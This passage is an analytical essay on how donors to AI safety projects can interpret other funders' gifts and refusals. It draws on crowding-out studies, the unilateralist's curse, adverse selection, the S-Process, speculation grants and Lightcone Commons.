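Economists have studied crowding out, in which an earlier gift reduces later giving, mostly with government grants. In the simplest theory, donors care only about how much a charity has to spend, so if the government taxes them to give it $100,000, they give $100,000 less. Andreoni (2019), in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, explains that this prediction can fail if people also enjoy giving or want to look generous.

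The effect of government grants on private gifts is hard to measure because some events increase both. After a natural disaster, for example, both donors and governments give more to the Red Cross. An early study by Abigail Payne accounted for this problem and found that private gifts fell by about half the amount of the grant. Andreoni and Payne then studied how much of the fall resulted from the charities' own actions.

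| Charities studied | Fall in private giving per $100 of government grants | Share of the fall due to less fundraising |
|---|---|---|
| More than 8,000 in the United States | About $75 | 70% |
| More than 13,000 in Canada | Close to $100 | 64% |

Many charities set a yearly fundraising goal and mostly stop asking for money once they reach it. In Canada, individual giving fell after a government grant, but the whole fall came from fundraising events such as gala dinners. People who gave directly gave more, perhaps because they took the grant as a sign of quality.

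Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith found a more encouraging pattern in over 5,000 applications for British lottery grants between 2002 and 2005. A panel of citizens scored the applications, and some charities won a grant while others with similar scores did not. The grants increased the winners' total income, and the increase lasted well beyond the year of the award. The evidence that a grant had attracted other money was strongest for charities with incomes below £1 million a year.

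In *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants*, Heutel (2014) found from the tax returns of American nonprofits that government grants increased private donations, especially to younger charities. Donors know less about a young charity, so they may learn more from a grant. This conflicts with the large fall in donations that Andreoni and Payne found, also in the United States. *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, a review of the research, compares four theories of how government money affects private giving and concludes that none of them adequately explains such mixed results.

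A new AI safety group looks more like Heutel's young charities than like a well-known one. Few people know whether it is any good, and its founders won't stop fundraising after a $5,000 gift when they still need $595,000. But these studies measured how private donors responded to a large institution's gift. The researcher gives before the institution does, and Heutel found no evidence that private donations affect government grants. Foundations may behave differently, but this result doesn't support the idea that small gifts bring in large ones.

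In AI safety, a large grant doesn't always deter smaller funders. In 2023, three Manifund regrantors gave Apollo Research $335,000 after it had received $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Manifund now considers this funding less exciting than some of its other successes because the regrantors were not first. Funders who want credit for discovering a group have a reason to give early, even if they would otherwise prefer to give last.

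A gift can also put off a donor who distrusts the giver. In 2024 one individual donor wrote that, as a rule of thumb, they avoided groups Open Philanthropy had funded, because they thought Open Philanthropy had bad judgment on AI policy. They took its support as weak to moderate evidence that a group's strategy wouldn't work. The rule hardly mattered in the end, because the donor looked at what each group was doing. One of their top five choices, Palisade Research, turned out to have Open Philanthropy's support.

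### What can a donor infer from a missing gift?

In the earlier example, 30 of every 100 organizations are strong, and a gift from the researcher raises the program officer's estimate that an organization is strong to 56%. The researcher turns down 68 of the 100, and only 12 of those are strong. If the officer knows that the researcher examined an organization and turned it down, the estimate should fall from 30% to 18%.

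Now suppose three donors with the same skill each examine the group and decide independently. Each gift triples the odds that the group is strong, and each refusal halves them.

| Donors who give, out of three who looked | Chance that the group is strong |
|---|---|
| All three | 92% |
| Two | 66% |
| One | 24% |
| None | 5% |

A group with one gift and two refusals is less likely to be strong than a group nobody has examined. But its donation page lists only the gift, so an officer who doesn't know about the refusals will put its chance of being strong at 56%, more than twice what it should be.

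Usually the officer won't know whether the other two donors examined the group. If each had a 50% chance of having done so, the right estimate after one gift is 44%. If each had a 10% chance, it is 54%. Missing gifts are therefore more worrying for a group that has been asking every funder for two years than for one that started last week. They also matter less if the donors who refused had talked to each other. If one copied the other's refusal, the officer should count the two refusals as one, which gives 39%.

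### Why the most optimistic donor tends to go first

When several donors judge a group separately, the one who thinks most highly of it is the most likely to give. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyze a more general version of this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Several well-meaning people each decide whether to take an action that affects everyone. Each estimates the action's value with some error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If any one of them can act alone, the most optimistic person's estimate determines whether the action is taken.

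Suppose the action is harmful, with a true value of −1, and people's estimates are typically off by 1. One person would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With *N* people, the chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − (1 − 0.16)^*N*

That is about 50% for four people and 82% for ten. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. As more people make independent estimates, the average tends to get closer to the truth, but the highest estimate tends to get further above it.

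The same thing can happen with early gifts. If ten donors with the researcher's skill examine every group, nearly all of the strong groups and 89% of the weak ones will receive at least one gift. An officer who learns only that somebody gave to a group should raise the estimated chance that it is strong from 30% to just 32%.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position assume they are the most optimistic and ask whether they would still go ahead. In one version of their model, the true values of possible actions and the errors in people's estimates are both spread around zero, typically differing from it by 1. Someone deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero. With two people, each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

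A $5,000 gift to a useless group wastes only $5,000 if nobody follows it. The mistake is more serious if others copy it, or if the project could do harm, as a clumsy lobbying campaign might. The opposite danger arises when any one person can block an action, as a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can with a veto. If smaller funders won't support a group that Coefficient has rejected, one overly pessimistic program officer can stop a good project. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that history does not clearly support discouraging people from acting alone.

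### Refusals that other donors never see

In *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund warns new donors that projects still seeking money tend to be those that informed funders have turned down, a problem known as adverse selection. The grantmaker describes rejected applications, with some details changed. Other donors later funded many of these projects. One academic proposed a supposedly new line of research that a scientist in a neighboring field recognized as common. Another applicant had spent an earlier grant and had neither results nor an explanation. More often, an applicant's earlier work had been mediocre.

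Some donors said they gave to a project because they were confident the fund would support it and they could pay sooner. The fund had already rejected several of these projects. A program officer who saw those gifts might count them as independent endorsements, even though the donors had only guessed, wrongly, that the fund would support the projects.

The fund often has good reasons to keep its refusals private. Some refusals depend on confidential information, such as evidence that an applicant faked data. Explaining refusals takes time, may discourage people from applying, and could lead other funders to reject the same applicants without evaluating them.

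Caution has drawbacks too. The grantmaker was trying to investigate minor concerns about one applicant when another funder funded the project, apparently with less checking. None of the concerns seem to have come true.

A commenter from Manifund doubted that the organization should put much effort into avoiding projects that others had turned down. To show when a few successes can outweigh many failures, the commenter imagined 100 projects, of which one does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each, and the rest do almost nothing. Funding them all does 600 units of good overall. But if two projects do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, funding them all does 1,000 units of net harm. The commenter thought the best projects were much better than the worst were bad. Another commenter was more worried, because a startup investor can lose only the money invested,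 while a bad AI safety project can damage things that don't belong to the donor.

Regrantors sometimes check for adverse selection. In June 2025 Neel Nanda gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship run by the magazine *Asterisk*. He wrote on Manifund that the fellowship had fallen into a gap between existing funders, so there was "not adverse selection in funding this."

Applicants can tell donors themselves that a funder passed them over. The AI Safety and Governance Fund, a small nonprofit, had received a speculation grant (a quick early payment recommended through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, or SFF) but no money from SFF's full evaluation round. Its representative told potential donors that the lack of money from the round should be "a downward update on the value of our work," but also a reason to think that an extra donation would do more. Feedback from the round later showed that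 two evaluators had liked the project. A third thought it might deserve some support but worried about its side effects and ranked other groups higher. A donor who knew only that the project got no money from the round might have assumed that the evaluators thought much less of it.

The representative was right that the two effects oppose each other. Suppose a donor can give a dollar either to a group the researcher refused, which has an 18% chance of being strong, or to one she supported, which has a 56% chance. Nobody else will fund the refused group, but if the dollar goes to the supported group, the program officer will cut that group's grant by 80 cents and spend the money on another project. If that other project has a 30% chance of being strong, giving to the supported group sends about 35 cents to strong groups on average, compared with 18 cents for the refused group. The refused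 group is the better choice only if the other project has less than about an 8% chance of being strong. Donors who think the large funders spend their last dollars badly may believe that, but others should hesitate to back a group just because nobody else will.

### Refusals that have nothing to do with quality

A refusal is evidence of weakness only if the funder might have said yes to a better group. Suppose a funder rules out half of all applications for reasons unrelated to quality, and judges the rest as well as the researcher does. A refusal should lower the officer's estimate from 30% to 25%, rather than to 18%. If the officer knows that the funder never supports the group's kind of work, the refusal shouldn't change the estimate.

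*A case for donating to AI risk reduction* (2024), written by an Open Philanthropy employee in a personal capacity, gives several reasons why large funders may not fund a project. They sometimes can't find or evaluate it in time, the law limits how much anyone can give to a political campaign, some organizations need to stay independent of the biggest funders, and those funders have decided not to support certain kinds of work. The employee argued that small donors can therefore do good that large funders would not have paid for. A commenter agreed that some excellent projects are hard for institutions to fund, but warned that some terrible ones are too.

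Politics can also affect which projects get money. Open Philanthropy mostly made grant recommendations to Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which decided whether to fund them. Luke Muehlhauser confirmed in *lukeprog's quick takes* that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-center advocacy on AI policy. He added that his team recommended such work to other funders and had millions of dollars available for it, but had found few projects that seemed good enough.

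A critic replied that a missing grant used to indicate that most of Open Philanthropy's staff did not think the project was better than those it funded, but that this had stopped being true as Good Ventures withdrew from some areas. Muehlhauser answered that it had never been true, because staff often disagreed and did not decide by majority vote. Either way, an outsider could not safely treat a missing grant as the staff's shared opinion of a group's quality.

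A funder's refusal to support a group is weaker evidence against that group if funders are reluctant to support its whole type of work. When Gavin Leech gave $5,000 to Apart Research, he compared it with four other groups that introduce people to AI safety, and noted on Manifund that three such groups also had trouble getting money from institutions.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy, whose director complained about funders' unclear criteria, did start with money from private donors and Lightspeed Grants, a program that made quick decisions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund later supported the center too. In 2025 its director, Jason Green-Lowe, announced that the center, which lobbied the US Congress for strong AI safety laws, couldn't get more money from its traditional donors and would have to close unless it found some within 30 days.

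The donor who was wary of Open Philanthropy's choices had named the center as a top candidate the year before, and now considered giving it $10,000. The donor wondered why more institutions weren't funding it. Their best guess was that institutions were too nervous about political work, but the donor also thought there might be some problem that outsiders couldn't see. The center looked competent to the donor, who admitted knowing little about politics. After sleeping on it, the donor gave the $10,000.

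The Center for AI Policy still ran out of money and stopped most of its work. A former employee later wrote that several people who knew the funders blamed the center's own mistakes more than any general dislike of advocacy. It had hired too quickly, some staff were in the wrong jobs, and two members of the founding team had left early. The employee came to give these problems more weight but still thought funders set the bar too high for advocacy groups, which by the employee's rough estimate received less than 3% of AI safety money.

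Both of the donor's guesses seem to have been partly right. The former employee knew of no funder that had dismissed the center without at least a brief evaluation, which makes the refusals more informative. But some institutions don't fund lobbying groups, however good they are. Suppose five institutions with the researcher's skill had each turned the center down independently. If all five were open to funding lobbying groups, the chance that the center was strong would fall from 30% to about 1%. If three of them never funded such groups, only two refusals would count, and the chance would fall to about 10%.

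## How can donors give publicly without misleading one another?

A program officer could avoid many of these mistakes by knowing which donors had examined a group themselves, and which had examined it and declined to give. Donation pages rarely show either. Two systems for allocating AI safety money collect much more of this information but share most of it only with funders and evaluators.

### How the S-Process divides money

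Jaan Tallinn gives much of his money through the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process." Six evaluators used it in the second half of 2023 (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). For each application, an evaluator states how much good another dollar would do at every level of funding.

Suppose two evaluators each have $100,000 to allocate. The first evaluator's top priority is to give the three-person testing group $60,000 for a first set of tests, and the remaining $40,000 would go to a policy group. The second would give everything to the policy group. The software alternates between them, spending a little at a time on each evaluator's best remaining option, until the testing group has $60,000 and the policy group has $140,000.

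After seeing a result like this, the evaluators vote on which topics to discuss, and they can change their figures until the last meeting ends. The funders set similar figures for the evaluators. These determine how much money each evaluator directs, and the funders can adjust the final amounts.

The testing group got its $60,000 even though one of the two evaluators would have given it nothing. The fund deliberately favors projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, and it warns that the grants don't represent the evaluators' average opinion. The most optimistic evaluator can therefore decide whether a group gets money. If six evaluators with the researcher's skill judged independently and one supporter was enough, seeing a grant would raise an outsider's estimate of the chance that a group is strong only from 30% to 37%. The outsider would learn more from the amount, because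 a group with several supporters would usually get a larger grant.

Evaluators who think a grant is a mistake can have the fund mark it with an asterisk in the published list. Nobody did this in that round. They may all have been comfortable with the grants, or they may not have wanted to criticize a colleague's choice in public. Evaluators can also publish their own figures from the beginning and end of the process. The early figures would be especially useful to other donors, because they show what each evaluator thought before the discussions.

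### Speculation grants

A full round takes six to eight months, and the three founders have savings for only half a year. The fund therefore lets about 40 people, called speculators, make quick grants from budgets that average about $500,000. Tallinn provides all of the money, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*. Each grant is an advance on what the full round later recommends. If a speculator gives the group $50,000 and the round recommends $120,000, the group gets another $70,000. If the round recommends only $20,000, the group keeps the $50,000 and gets nothing more.

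A speculation grant is also the only way to guarantee an application a place in the full round, according to the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. An evaluator can let in an application without one, but this is rare, and over 95% of applications evaluated in past rounds had one. The main round in 2026 was expected to distribute $14 million to $28 million.

The researcher's $5,000 helps the group only if a program officer notices it and thinks better of the group. A speculator's grant gets the group considered regardless of what the evaluators think of the speculator. But nearly every group in the round has such a grant, so evaluators can't use it to tell the groups apart.

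Evaluators may still lean on other people's opinions because they have so little time. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), Mowshowitz, who has taken part in the fund's process four times, reports that the latest round had over 200 applications even after this filter. Evaluators were supposed to spend 30 hours on the round, or about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz spent more, in some past rounds several times more, and still felt "starved for time."

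The fund also scores its speculators by having evaluators in the next round judge how much good each speculation grant did compared with the best dollar spent in that round. If the speculator is also an evaluator, the software leaves out that person's figures. In the fund's example, Alice has a budget of $200,000 and grants $50,000 to one group, leaving her $150,000. The evaluators judge that the grant did as much good as $33,000 spent as well as the round's best dollar, and Tallinn has set aside enough to triple all such values. The fund therefore adds $99,000 to Alice's budget, bringing it to $249,000. If the evaluators had seen no value in the grant, her budget would have stayed at $150,000.

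Speculators get this feedback within months, whereas GiveWiki tried to score donors on how projects turned out. But Alice gains budget by predicting what the evaluators will like. If the evaluators all overrate interpretability research, speculators who overrate it too will gain influence, and more accurate ones will lose it. Speculators would also have a reason to gamble on projects with a small chance of great success and a large chance of doing damage if the formula counted a harmful grant as zero rather than negative.

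The evaluators' recommendations in 2023 were sometimes far from what speculators had already given:

| Group | Speculation grant | Full round's recommendation | Further payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $250,000 | $410,000 | $160,000 |
| Rethink Priorities' AI governance team | $175,000 | $402,000 | $227,000 |
| SLT Summit organizers | $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Topos Institute | $70,000 | $4,000 | $0 |

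Across the round, speculators gave about $1.7 million more than the evaluators later recommended for the same groups. In 2025 the excess was about $590,000, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). These excesses don't prove that the speculators chose badly. MATS, for example, got $885,000 from speculators and a recommendation of only $48,000, but the evaluators knew that Lightspeed Grants had already recommended nearly $300,000 for it. The fund's table lists no speculation grant for most groups it supported in 2023, including Timaeus, so the entry rule probably became strict later.

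Outside donors could easily mistake a speculation grant for the fund's considered opinion, because the 2023 table gives the amounts but not the speculators' names. By February 2025, only 18 of the roughly 40 speculators had agreed to be listed publicly. The fund warned in its *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* that individuals choose these grants, not a committee that reflects the fund's values.

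### Lightcone Commons

In July 2026 Lightcone Infrastructure launched Lightcone Commons, a platform that opens the S-Process to other funders. Oliver Habryka, who runs it, helped design the speculation grants and is a speculator. He expected funders to give $15 million to $25 million in the first round. The tentative list of funders included Tallinn, Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, with the two funds expected to give about $2 million each. Applications closed in late August, and by November Lightcone Commons had announced that the round's grants were decided.

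Each funder would rather give last, and the platform tries to solve this by having funders who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose a larger funder with $2 million wants the three-person group to get up to $100,000, and a smaller funder with $1 million wants it to get up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, so the larger funder pays about $67,000 and the smaller one about $33,000. The smaller funder then pays the next $50,000 alone, which brings its total to about $83,000.

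If the two funders had acted separately, the amount each paid would have depended on who gave first. The larger funder would have paid nothing if the smaller one had already granted $150,000, while the smaller one would have paid only $50,000 if the larger one had first granted $100,000. On the platform, all funders approve their final amounts together, so none of them gains by waiting.

A funder can still gain by hiding its interest. If the larger funder claimed it didn't want to fund the group, the smaller one would pay the full $150,000. The larger one would save $67,000, and the group would lose nothing. Mowshowitz thinks people can game the system somewhat, but that it would be obvious if they did. That is more plausible for a dozen funders who talk to one another than for hundreds of Anthropic employees whose preferences nobody knows. Mowshowitz also has a stake in the platform because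 he is one of its first evaluators, who receive 2% of the money that funders direct through them. Lightcone charges another 3%.

When several donors split a project's cost, its support can look broader than it is. Habryka estimates that a funder needs about 50 hours to judge projects directly, but only about 10 to decide which evaluators to trust. Many busy donors will probably rely on evaluators. If five of them trust the same one, a group may have five funders although only one person examined its work. A list of evaluators would therefore be more useful to the program officer than a list of funders.

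One evaluator's opinion can also contribute to several endorsements of the same group. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists Mowshowitz as an evaluator. Mowshowitz is also a speculator, evaluates for Lightcone Commons, and publishes a guide for donors. A donor who sees a group with a speculation grant, two larger grants and a place in the guide might count four endorsements. Mowshowitz could have influenced all four, though the larger grants would usually reflect other people's views too.

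For projects that can't wait for the next quarterly round, a funder can give someone a budget for immediate grants. If that direct grantor gives a group $10,000 and the next round allots it $60,000, the first $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget and the group gets the other $50,000. The repayment should encourage people to act early by removing the cost of going first, but that cost was part of what made an early gift a credible signal.

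How much a direct grantor still risks depends on how popular the project is. A $10,000 grant costs the grantor's budget $1,000 on average if the chance of repayment is 90%, and $9,000 if it is 10%. Other donors should therefore learn more from a grant to an unfashionable group than from a grant to one that everybody expects the next round to fund.

The arrangements also differ in who gets to see what, and when:

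| Arrangement | What people can see | Who can see it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund regrant | Regrantor, amount and usually reasons | Anyone | While other donors are still deciding |
| Speculation grant | That a speculator supported the group | Other speculators and the evaluators, then the public | Before the full evaluation |
| S-Process round | Evaluators' figures and arguments | Evaluators and funders; the public sees the final amounts | During the round; final amounts afterward |
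| Lightcone Commons | Evaluators' rankings and most of their reasons | Participating funders and evaluators | Before funders commit money |

The public may learn much less from Lightcone Commons than participants do. Funders choose whether to publish their grants, and evaluators choose whether to publish their rankings, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply*. An Anthropic employee who joins as a funder could read the reasons behind a ranking, while a colleague outside the platform might see only a name and an amount.

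### What one donor can do

Donors can keep their judgments independent without joining a platform, most simply by writing down their opinions before looking at who else has given. In *Evaluations from Manifund's EA Community Choice initiative*, two people with $600 between them describe doing this over three evenings. They went through the projects separately, marked each one yes, no or maybe, and then compared notes. They gave the most money to projects that both thought stood out. They cared more about sending an extra signal of support than about giving any project another $10. Their account shows that small donors can do this, but not that it leads to better choices.

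Donors can also help by publishing the opinion they held before seeing anyone else's gift. Suppose the researcher scores the group 8 out of 10, and the program officer scores it 4 before seeing her gift. The officer then averages the two scores and publishes a 6. A third donor who averages the researcher's 8 and the officer's 6 gets 7, which gives the researcher's opinion three times as much weight as the officer's. If the officer had published the 4, the third donor would have gotten 6.

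Donors can also say which evidence they gathered themselves. The researcher might write that she spent an afternoon running the group's code but took a colleague's word about the founders. Writing this takes a few minutes, and the program officer learns whom else to ask. But it may embarrass her if she did very little work, and Karlan and List's survey found no evidence that describing a donor's research makes the donor's name more persuasive.

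If donors disclose their personal ties, other donors can discount gifts to friends and still take the rest into account. Banning such gifts would have a larger downside, because in a field as small as AI safety, a ban would often exclude the people who know a group best. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that Scott Alexander's grants program funded 42 of 654 applications and turned down some good ones because of complicated conflicts of interest.

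Publishing refusals would fill the largest gap in the public record, but a bare list of names could unfairly hurt applicants. Alexander's program refused some good ideas because it ran out of money or couldn't evaluate them in enough depth. If it had listed all 612 rejected applicants, other funders might have thought less of the ones with good ideas. A donor who names a group it refused should also give the reason, ideally after letting the founders check the facts. That takes time, and some reasons are confidential.

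Funders can publish their acceptance rates without naming anyone. *December 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, reports that in 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund accepted 54% of the applications that passed its first look. Alexander's program accepted about 6%.

| Share of applicants funded | Strong groups among those funded | Strong groups among those refused |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 56% | None |
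| 6% | 100% | 25% |

The less selective funder has to support some weak groups to reach 54%, while the more selective one has to refuse many strong ones. A grant from a very selective funder can therefore be better evidence that a group is strong, but a refusal can be worse evidence that it is weak. Real funders make mistakes, so other donors can learn less from their grants and refusals than this comparison implies.

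An anonymous gift provides the same money without giving later donors a name to follow. It may also protect the giver's judgment. Mowshowitz warns that new funders may find it hard to have normal conversations once people know they are giving money away. But anonymity also hides conflicts of interest and keeps donors from building a public record of good choices.

A pseudonym avoids part of this problem. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators use one, so others on the platform can follow their choices from round to round without knowing who they are. Those users then have to judge evaluators by their choices rather than their fame. Habryka expects pseudonymous evaluators to attract less money from new funders, who can't look up anything else about them. Pseudonyms would also make evaluators' ties to applicants harder to spot.

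### Pledges that lapse below a minimum

The researcher could also pledge $5,000 on the condition that the group raises $300,000 by March. If it fell short, she would pay nothing, so she wouldn't fund a group that never opens. Refunds, which protect donors in the same way, modestly raised giving in the Florida appeal. But a conditional pledge is a weaker signal than a gift, because she may never have to pay it. If the group has a 20% chance of reaching its minimum, her pledge costs her only $1,000 on average.

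A condition about money also doesn't stop donors from copying one another. If the first few pledges are public, later donors may join because the total is rising, and the group can reach $300,000 without anyone new examining its work. Manifund has listed a proposal by Jordan Braunstein that combines Kickstarter-style pledges with temporary anonymity to make joining a collective effort less risky. Donors could use the same combination to keep their judgments independent.

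Suppose five donors with the researcher's skill examine a group and each decide secretly whether to pledge. Pledges take effect and become public only if at least three donors make them. A group that meets this minimum has an 83% chance of being strong, compared with 39% if a single pledge were enough. But about a third of strong groups would fall short because only one or two of the five donors would recognize them. Donors who care most about finding neglected projects might prefer a lower minimum, while those worried about harmful projects might prefer a higher one.

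The 83% figure also depends on the donors deciding independently. If they discuss the group before pledging, hiding the pledges on the website won't help. The scheme also needs someone to recruit five competent people, and the field is already short of them.

### Open records or sealed judgments?

Donors who publish their choices and reasons let outsiders find mistakes and ask for explanations, as a commenter did about Weinberg's budget at Manifund. A reader might also know something about a founder that every evaluator missed. People also need a long record of donors' choices to work out which donors are good judges.

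Donors can keep their judgments independent by sealing them, which means writing them down and not sharing them until everyone has finished. This can stop a cascade from starting, since nobody sees an earlier choice to copy. Donors can publish sealed judgments later, but a program officer who has seen the researcher's name can't go back to forming an opinion without it. This is a good reason to seal judgments first and publish them afterward.

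On Lightcone Commons, evaluators can currently see one another's rankings by default, and Lightcone encourages them to comment and debate. This should help them catch errors, but an evaluator who starts late may begin with somebody else's ranking. Lightcone could reduce this risk by hiding the rankings until each evaluator has submitted a first version, though evaluators would then save less time by dividing up the work.

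A group with a month of savings can't wait for a quarterly round, so it will survive only if someone gives early. That donor could give immediately and keep the gift private until the round's evaluators have recorded their first opinions. The evaluators might still need to know that the group has the money, so that they don't fund the same costs twice, and Lightcone could tell them the amount without naming the donor.

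The Survival and Flourishing Fund could compare its evaluators' early and final figures to measure how much discussion changes their minds. If the final figures are usually much closer together, outsiders should not treat them as independent judgments. The comparison would not show whether discussion made the evaluators more accurate, because nobody knows how much good most of the groups did. Evaluators could also make checkable predictions before and after discussion, such as whether a group will release its first test within a year. The results would show whether discussion helped, at least on questions of that kind.
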